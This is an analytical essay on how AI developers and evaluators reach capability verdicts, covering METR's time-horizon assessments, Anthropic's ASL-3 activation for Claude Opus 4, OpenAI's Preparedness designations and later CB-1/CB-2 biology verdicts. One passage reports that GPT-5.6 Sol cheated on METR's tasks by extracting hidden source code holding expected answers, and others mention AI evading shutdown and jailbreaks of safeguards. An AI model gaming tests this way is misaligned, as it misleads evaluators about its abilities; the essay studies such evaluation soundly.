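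Bowen and colleagues tested four 2024 models to show what two sets of results would add. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

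| Model | Correct answers to the multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 resembles GPT-4o in its knowledge and Gemini in its refusals. A developer needs both results to see that o1's safety depends on its safeguards, so the developer has to protect the weights from theft and keep users from fine-tuning the refusals away.

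*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, used limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it described as arbitrary. With a knowledge limit of 80%, all four models would pass on ability. The compliance figures are uncertain too. A rate of 15% on 39 requests is about six requests, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 30%, above the limit. The exercise illustrates the method well, but it can't establish whether any of these models was safe.

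The main objection is that a developer needs only one good argument. If a model can't help with a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. A developer that has underestimated a model's ability through under-testing will also need those safeguards sooner than it thinks. Somebody could steal a helpful-only version, but Bowen and colleagues believe strict security can manage that risk. They also recommend treating every capability result as a lower bound and leaving a margin above it.

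### Why a verdict expires

A verdict that was correct at release can become wrong even if the model's weights stay the same, because over the following years people may find better prompts, write better scaffolds and pay less for computing. Anthropic's survey question about Opus 4.6 covered only the next three months, to about May 2026, but the verdict "does not cross" has no end date.

Some frameworks ask developers to allow for under-testing. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a forecast of how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next assessment, and Google sets its alert thresholds below its capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates how well such policies account for enhancements made after training. One company it rated at 25% promises to consider "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem", which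 is sensible but covers only the tools that attackers already have.

METR stated both a margin and a period in its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers, which were AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. It reached its verdict in three steps:

1. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
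2. It projected the growth of OpenAI's models forward, assuming that the company might already have had similar models in internal use for 60 days. The top of the projected range for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR expected most reasonable methods to stay below 20 hours.
3. It judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either danger.

The 20-hour figure is about seven times the measured one. METR concluded that OpenAI's further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held, but added that it "cannot rule out significant trend-breaks". It also listed the assurances it relied on but did not verify, such as OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Readers can therefore tell when the verdict expires and what would overturn it sooner.

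AISI tracked a similar measure for cybersecurity and reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed its trend. It could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. Both solved nearly all of its longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the tests could no longer measure how far above the trend the models were.

By June 2026, when METR's six months had run out, it was struggling to measure a newer OpenAI model at all. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

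- METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours.
- Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The standard method may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. The first estimate is within the 20 hours that METR had projected in November, and the other two are far above it. METR did not consider any of the three robust, but it still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from that trend, and METR could not rule out from its own measurements that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so.

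## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards that its policy prescribes for dangerous models, but wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. About a year later, METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol left a similar doubt, yet METR gave a negative verdict.

### The threshold and the two standards

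The doubt concerned CBRN-3, the threshold at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. The hypothetical attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is uncertain how to choose a threshold. It keeps a private list of abilities that would call for stronger measures.

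The policy words the threshold in two slightly different ways. In the main table, a model reaches it by helping people "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. The appendix of detailed definitions uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Taken literally, the appendix wording sets a much lower threshold, because help with a single stage could be enough. The difference matters for Opus 4 because testers found it much more useful at some stages than at others.

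The ASL-2 standard applies below CBRN-3. Under it, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, publishes a model card, enforces a usage policy and maintains security that is likely to stop most opportunistic thieves. Under ASL-3, the safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security must protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. The ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The policy justifies this exclusion on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such programmes' ability to do harm. The choice of ASL-3 over a stronger standard therefore also depends on a negative finding at the next capability threshold.

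### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the warning

Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 under ASL-2. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* described the model as "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. The main evidence was a trial in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside contractors scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model, and Anthropic had decided that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Every plan, including those written with the model's help, contained critical mistakes.

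Other results were less reassuring. On a long virology task, a score below 50% would have ruled out the dangerous ability and one above 80% would have ruled it in. Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7%, and Anthropic acknowledged that this test alone could not rule the ability in or out. One employee in the trial scored 91% with the model's help.

Anthropic warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". The combination of "probability" and "may" made the warning almost impossible to prove false, but Anthropic acted on it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Opus 4, explains that after the Sonnet 3.7 launch the company decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required, and it expected them to need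 several rounds of improvement. The tests on Opus 4 therefore did not have to justify the new safeguards, and could only have shown that they were unnecessary or insufficient.

### How the results became words

Anthropic tested Opus 4 together with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the main biology results from the models' shared system card, with Anthropic's wording for Opus 4.

| Evidence | Limits set by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's words on Opus 4 |
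|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable. 5 times or more: significant extra risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Some improvement | Large improvement in places | "substantially increased risk in certain parts" |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50%: rule out. Above 80%: rule in | 55% | 83% | "increases our level of concern" |
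| Virology task 2 | The same | 63.5% | 72% | The same |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | "well below the threshold of concern" |

In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the internet-only average, below the limit of 2.8, so Anthropic could have called the result acceptable under its own rule. Instead, Anthropic called the result too close to the limit. In effect it applied a safety margin, but it did not say how wide the margin was or whether it had chosen it beforehand.

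Some margin was sensible, because an error of three points is plausible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for the Opus 4 group would have put the increase above 2.8. The scoring also affected the results. When Deloitte, which graded the plans, updated its rubric, the figure for Sonnet 3.7 fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. If the old rubric had raised the Opus 4 figure in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5. The proportion might have been different, but where a model stood relative to the limit evidently depended a good deal on how Deloitte marked the plans.

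The upper limit had a more basic fault, which was that no group could reach it. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. In a reply quoted there, someone writing from Anthropic's side concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adds that the company measures uplift in several ways. Anthropic did give an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the average score of 80% that Anthropic had registered in advance for Sonnet 3.7, a group could reach it, but it is only 3.2 times the control group's score, far below the fivefold limit.

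The red-teaming had no preset limit. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and then reported whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 did increase the risk for certain parts of the process but remained poor at other key parts. Both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still made critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Anthropic had written the same about Sonnet 3.7, but without "for many actors". The added words leave open the possibility that some attackers might have succeeded, with Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4.

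Opus 4 scored 83% on the first virology task, above the 80% threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in, but Anthropic wrote only that the result increased its concern. That wording is reasonable, because the 83% was the best of five attempts and Anthropic describes a rule-in as requiring "consistent, reliable performance", usually in trials with people. By that standard, though, no score on this task could rule the capability in by itself, so the threshold's label was misleading.

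Most of the remaining tests showed no clear difference between the models. Both models answered 17 of the 33 weapons questions better than experts did, slightly fewer than earlier models. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people grade it by hand. Anthropic had reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in one system card and 18 in the next. No model managed to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' checks. Without search tools, Opus 4 reached human level in three of four categories of multiple-choice laboratory questions.

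The evidence against a negative finding came from the trial, the experts and the virology tasks, but none of them showed that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that the model behaved "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before, which is informative but hard to compare with a threshold.

### Not determined, or not ruled out

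In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities "actually require" ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could have written the same about a model that was halfway through its tests and had shown no sign of danger. In the longer activation report, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", which implies that it had looked for grounds to exclude the capability and not found enough.

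*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, quotes the announcement's statement that Anthropic had "determined that clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had therefore determined that it could not exclude the risk, but had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic reached this conclusion. The system card explains this better than the announcement does, although it leaves out the thresholds and results that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

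The system card adds further variants. Anthropic could not "clearly" rule out ASL-3 risks, could not "conclusively" rule out ASL-3 capabilities, and had not determined whether Opus 4 had "definitively" passed the threshold. A company that cannot conclusively rule out a capability may still think it unlikely, and one that has not determined whether a model has definitively passed a threshold may think it probably has. These phrases are therefore compatible with almost any probability that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and Anthropic did not give an estimate.

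The phrases also refer to different things. "Capabilities" are a property of the model, "risks" depend partly on attackers, and the "need" for a standard depends on the policy. Anthropic understated the need. Its policy puts the burden of proof on showing that a lower standard is enough, and the glossary defines the ASL-3 standard as one "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards under those rules once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the capability, even though Anthropic was still unsure whether the model had that capability.

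This also makes "precautionary" slightly ambiguous. Anthropic wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, which suggests a voluntary step. The decision after Sonnet 3.7 was voluntary, but by the time of the release, the company was not permitted to return to ASL-2 without a demonstration it said it could not provide.

### The other two verdicts

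At the same time, Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed the ASL-4 standard and that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3. A reader who remembers only "Anthropic could not rule it out" misses these two negative findings, which are easier to prove wrong than the statement about Opus 4 and CBRN-3.

Anthropic's policy required it to confirm, before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, that those safeguards were enough and ASL-4 was not needed. For weapons, that meant showing that the model was well below the CBRN-4 threshold, which Anthropic defined at the time as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level doctoral biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

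Anthropic wrote that it could "confidently" rule this out. The published evidence was thinner than that word suggests:

- One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity tested the model for two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.
- On six computational biology tasks, the models clearly stayed below the lower limit on four. On another, half the outputs from the two new models were above it, although some models had found the answers in the literature.
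- On questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 0.41. Anthropic declined to treat this as strong evidence, because a series of small gains can hide the crossing of a threshold.

Anthropic also called its work on these threat models "still preliminary", but its verdict was probably right. A model that still makes critical errors when helping novices is unlikely to turn junior biologists into a world-class team, though the biologists would catch some errors that novices would miss. However, the argument relies heavily on Opus 4 resembling Sonnet 3.7, while the case for ASL-3 relied on Opus 4 being clearly better.

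The verdict on Sonnet 4 has a different weakness. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, above the 50% rule-out threshold but below the rule-in threshold, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic commented only that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", although the relevant comparison for a negative verdict is with the rule-out threshold. The additional evidence came from the red-teaming and the trial, where the 1.70-fold increase was comfortably below the limit. However, the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the results to change its conclusion.

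Anthropic used almost the same sentence about Sonnet 4 in two documents. It wrote in the system card that the model's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", and in the activation report that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The system card's wording is easier to defend, because "did not approach" would suit a model that had failed the virology tasks, and Sonnet 4 did better than that.

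### What the safeguards covered

The most visible change for users was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited and permitted conversations. They are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that consistently get past the protections, because someone building a weapon would need long and repeated help. They are not meant to stop a user from learning a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

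Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees now need a second person's approval to access the model weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so stealing such a large file would take longer. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just within the 5 to 10% forecast in its policy.

The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes Anthropic's explanation that biology accounts for "the vast majority of the risk". Jailbreaks that outsiders had demonstrated with chemical weapons therefore did not test the new protections. Anthropic also ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes, so its statement about CBRN capabilities was in practice mostly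 about biology.

Anthropic's ordinary test of clearly harmful requests covers many subjects besides weapons, and the safeguards raised the share of harmless responses on it only slightly, from 98.43% to 98.76%. But when Anthropic reran the biology prompts, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer.

### The determination that did not follow

Anthropic called the step provisional. It said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2 if the stronger protections proved unnecessary. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. This condition was looser than its policy, under which ASL-2 is appropriate only for a model that is *sufficiently far* below the threshold. A model just under the threshold would meet only the announcement's condition.

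Anthropic does not appear to have published a final determination for Opus 4 in either direction. Its log of policy updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, contains none for that model but includes a later one for Opus 4.6. Within months, the company's attention had moved to the next threshold. The biology section of the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for the updated model of August 2025, begins with tests for ruling out ASL-4 and then lists "additional" automated tests for ASL-3.

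This is understandable, because once Anthropic had built the safeguards and expected later models to be more capable, a finding about Opus 4 would have changed little inside the company. The safeguards would have stayed after a positive finding, and if Anthropic had removed them after a negative one, it would have needed them again for the next model. But "not yet determined" suggests that a determination is coming, and a reader in May 2025 could reasonably have expected one.

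### Objections

Critics objected that Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 without saying publicly what ASL-4 was. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level before it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it released Opus 4. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", but it did not mention the dropped promise in its website summary of the update.

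An Anthropic employee replied online that the company had not abandoned ASL-4. The policy included the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both and ruled them out. This answers part of the objection, because the policy defined CBRN-4, and evaluators can find that a model doesn't require ASL-4 safeguards without knowing what those safeguards are.

The reply is less convincing on two other points. The 2023 promise concerned tests as well as thresholds, and a reader who sees only a verbal definition can't tell what result would have counted as crossing it. Moreover, if the tests had gone the other way, Anthropic would have had a model that required safeguards it had not yet specified, and could not have released it under its own rules. That gave it a strong reason to find that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4. (AI R&D-4 is a different case, because despite its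 number it did not require ASL-4 safeguards.)

A more cynical objection is that the announcement was good publicity, since calling a model possibly dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives, but the record doesn't look like a stunt arranged for a launch. Anthropic had published outlines of its ASL-3 plans in October 2024 and warned about the next model three months before the release. It had also gathered evidence that its competitors lacked. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. However, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, the same month it announced that it had met the standard. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the threats the standard covered were highly sophisticated ones working for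 a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

The objection I find hardest to answer on Anthropic's behalf would be unfair if it were only about delay.

Activating the safeguards as a precaution let Anthropic avoid making a finding. The model had a virology score above the company's own rule-in threshold, and experts had reported substantially increased risk in places. By writing "not yet determined", Anthropic avoided saying either that it was selling a model that could help a novice towards a weapon, or that the model was safe enough without the new protections.

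Anthropic argues that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that applying the safeguards at once was safer than waiting for an answer. This is a good defense of the May 2025 decision, because a positive finding would have led to the same safeguards, but it does not explain the silence afterwards. Governments would have learned from a finding whether a model on general sale could give this kind of help, and other developers whether models of similar ability needed more than baseline protection. Anthropic's own safeguards did not depend on the answer, so it had little reason to run the trials that might have produced a finding.

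## Treating a model as over the threshold without finding that it is

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4 with safeguards that it was not sure the model needed, OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent. What had been an exception soon became the usual way to release a strong model. Treating a model as over a threshold lets a developer protect the public without first settling the hard question of whether the model is over it. But the developer then makes no finding, and a label given to every new model doesn't help readers tell models apart.

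### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too.

In biology, a model counts as High if it meaningfully helps novices make a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes something that currently limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

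ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology without "definitive evidence". The company used almost the same words about GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI made its first cybersecurity designation in February 2026, for a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but this time it explained its caution by saying that it could not rule the capability out. This statement is more useful because it would be false if OpenAI's tests had excluded the capability, whereas a company can nearly always say truthfully that it is being careful.

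With GPT-6 Astra, the doubt was about the next level up, *Critical* cyber capabilities. OpenAI settled it within a month, whereas Anthropic does not appear to have published a final answer about Opus 4. One likely reason is that more depended on OpenAI's answer, since a Critical model needs safeguards that a High one does not. Another is that a team can test an attack on a browser in days, while a trial of laboratory work with novices takes months.

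### Anthropic's new policy

When Anthropic announced a complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it described the original as a set of "if-then" commitments, which required certain safeguards if a model passed a threshold. But models had come close to thresholds without Anthropic being able to tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". It had applied the safeguards anyway. That protected its own models, but a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous is badly placed to persuade other developers and governments to act.

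In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For novel ones, it promises to extend protections of that strength to more uses of the model. It includes security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves only in its recommendations for the industry.

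Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models, and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and considers their abilities together with the possible attackers and the safeguards. Each report rates overall risk, using a word such as "low". Like xAI's rating of Grok 4, this rating describes risk rather than ability, so it can't replace a capability verdict. It is also hard to prove wrong, because a word like "low" has no agreed probability, although Anthropic announced that the reports would "quantify risk".

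The change does reduce one incentive for Anthropic not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund discuss this incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to think that openness about real constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. An update in April partly addressed this concern by authorising the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of risk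 reports and approve the reviewers.

Regular reports also give a company a chance to correct itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August risk report downgraded Anthropic's verdict from February. System cards describe a model at release, and Anthropic has no comparable routine for revisiting old cards.

### Known weapons: "difficult to say"

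The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons and split chemical and biological weapons into two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 resembles the old CBRN-3 threshold (significant help for people with basic technical training), but covers only known chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons.

Anthropic has not settled on one way of saying where its models stand on CB-1. Summaries can easily lose the distinction between treating a model as over the threshold and finding that it is. For example, *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial guide, summarises the status of *Claude Mythos Preview*, from April 2026, as "likely crossed", which is a finding about the model. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, then treated Mythos 5 as having the capability.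 Three weeks later, it described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, as "limited", with some uncertainty.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September as having CB-1 capabilities because each was more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" the same way. This is a sound reason for keeping the safeguards, but it isn't evidence that any of the models has the capabilities, because Anthropic was also unsure about the earlier ones.

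The burden of proof has also shifted. With Opus 4, Anthropic looked for grounds to exclude the capability. It said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", which doesn't require such a search. Anthropic also says it may discuss a threshold in less detail if the relevant safeguards are already in place. That is a reasonable way to use limited testing time, but it makes a clear answer about whether a model has crossed the threshold less likely.

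The Mythos 5.1 card words the same finding with three different strengths. In the summary, Anthropic writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and explains that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. In the main discussion, Anthropic writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence". After the automated test results, it writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The first is a positive verdict, the second is close to no verdict, and the third only declines to rule the capabilities out. Anthropic applies the same safeguards in all three cases, so its procedures don't require it to choose between them. But a government official who wants to know whether a novice could now get this kind of help needs to know which one Anthropic means.

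Changes to the tests also no longer affect how Anthropic treats its models. In July, "high concern" on the test of designing virus DNA meant evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it meant meeting every criterion for all ten pathogens on every method, which is far harder. Anthropic may have been correcting a mistake, since the older definition allowed a model to reach "high concern" without reaching "low concern". Either way, the change could not have affected how Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1.

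If a developer treats a model as dangerous without finding that it is, its firmest claim is that the safeguards are on, so outsiders should care a good deal about whether they are. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the disclosure doesn't show that anyone misused the gap. But treating a model as dangerous gives no protection where the safeguards don't apply, and readers of the model reports could not have known about this gap.

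### Novel weapons: the border case of Mythos 5

The CB-2 verdicts are more informative because Anthropic still says whether each model reaches the threshold. It has judged that Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all fall short. Mythos 5 was the hardest to judge, and Anthropic placed it "near the border".

The threshold had changed two weeks earlier. Under version 3.0 of the policy, a model reached the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help attackers, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that had the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, introduced the present test of whether the model can replace scarce specialists. The potential harm has to be catastrophic, but the policy no longer includes the comparison with COVID-19.

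ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the new definition as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. In its list of policy changes, however, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to track the danger better. The second description seems more accurate. A smaller harm is enough to meet the new definition, but the requirement for the kind of help is stricter, because a model can help a team significantly without replacing anybody.

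The change of definition matters for Mythos 5 because Anthropic wrote, in the same summary as the negative verdict, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very nearly the help the old definition described. The verdict might still have been negative under the old wording, if the weapons concerned could not have caused damage on the required scale. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic fitted the definition to the model, and a threshold about replacing experts is arguably easier to test. Still, reporting the verdict under both definitions would have taken little extra work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in under five months, so readers who compare verdicts across models often have to compare thresholds too.

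Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be over the threshold came from a plant biology exercise. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

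With only six teams, generalists would take both top places one time in five by chance if specialist knowledge made no difference. So the result doesn't show that generalists do better, but it is consistent with the worrying possibility that the model had made the specialists' knowledge unnecessary. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. But graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

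Anthropic weighed this against two weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment, tending to extend whatever plan the user proposed, even when it had identified flaws, and underestimating how errors build up over a long programme. Anthropic added that models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best results from them takes considerable scientific skill. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans turned out to have critical gaps.

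These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a leading specialist in general, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can do so in any area at all. Anthropic thought that such replacement "may now be possible in a few areas", and a weapons team would need it only in the area relevant to its work. Nobody could check whether the model's biological designs would have worked, so both the impressive results and the flaws are judgments about written plans.

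### The same verdicts with different safeguards

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a negative verdict on CB-2 and expanded its safeguards anyway. The public version, Fable 5, launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and only vetted users could get the full model. Opus 5 launched in July with the same pair of verdicts, but Anthropic did not expand its safeguards in the same way.

| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Biology safeguards |
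|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | "Difficult to say"; treated as met | Not crossed, but "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before | ASL-3, plus new limits on biology research for general users |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | "Difficult to say"; treated as met | Not crossed, and less capable than Mythos 5 | ASL-3, as for Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | "Difficult to say"; treated as met | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" | The same expanded safeguards as Mythos 5 |

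A reader could not have predicted the last column from the verdicts alone. In effect, Anthropic has a third level between CB-1 and CB-2, with no name or published definition. The extra safeguards look much like those that version 3.0 prescribed for a model over the novel-weapons threshold, which were protections of ASL-3 strength on a wider range of uses. A positive verdict on Mythos 5 would therefore have changed fairly little about how Anthropic ran its own product. It would mainly have drawn attention to the stronger security that Anthropic recommends to the industry but does not itself promise. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

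The lighter safeguards for Opus 5 depend on it being less dangerous than Mythos 5, but the automated tests did not show that it was. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better. Opus 5 got 0.59 on a virology test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, and designed working DNA for seven of ten pathogens, compared with two for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran no sessions with human experts, on the grounds that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5.

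The main published evidence for that ranking was a small experiment in protein design. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran the task twice with an early version of Opus 5, which failed both times. In one run, it stopped trying to distinguish between the two proteins and submitted 17 unranked designs.

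Anthropic attributed such failures partly to excessive checking. In several cases, Opus 5 spent hours on elaborate ways to verify its work and ran out of time. This is a weakness in a tool, but an attacker could allow a second day or tell the model to check less. The ranking had some other support, since Opus 5 also did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures of the RNA task when both could learn from earlier attempts. Anthropic may well have ranked the models correctly, but three runs of one task are weak evidence.

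When the filters on Fable 5 block a biology request, the system passes it to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much assistance. If that ranking of the two models were wrong, the blocked requests would go to an equally able model with lighter safeguards.

Anthropic again split its newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, into a filtered public version and a version for vetted users. On the *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, it justifies this by citing the model's high ability in biology and cybersecurity, without mentioning a threshold. The same page lists protein-design scores of 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards. On that task, at least, a newer Opus outscored a model that Anthropic considered too risky to offer the public without extra limits. A ranking that justified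 lighter safeguards in July may not hold for the next generation.

### One missing step

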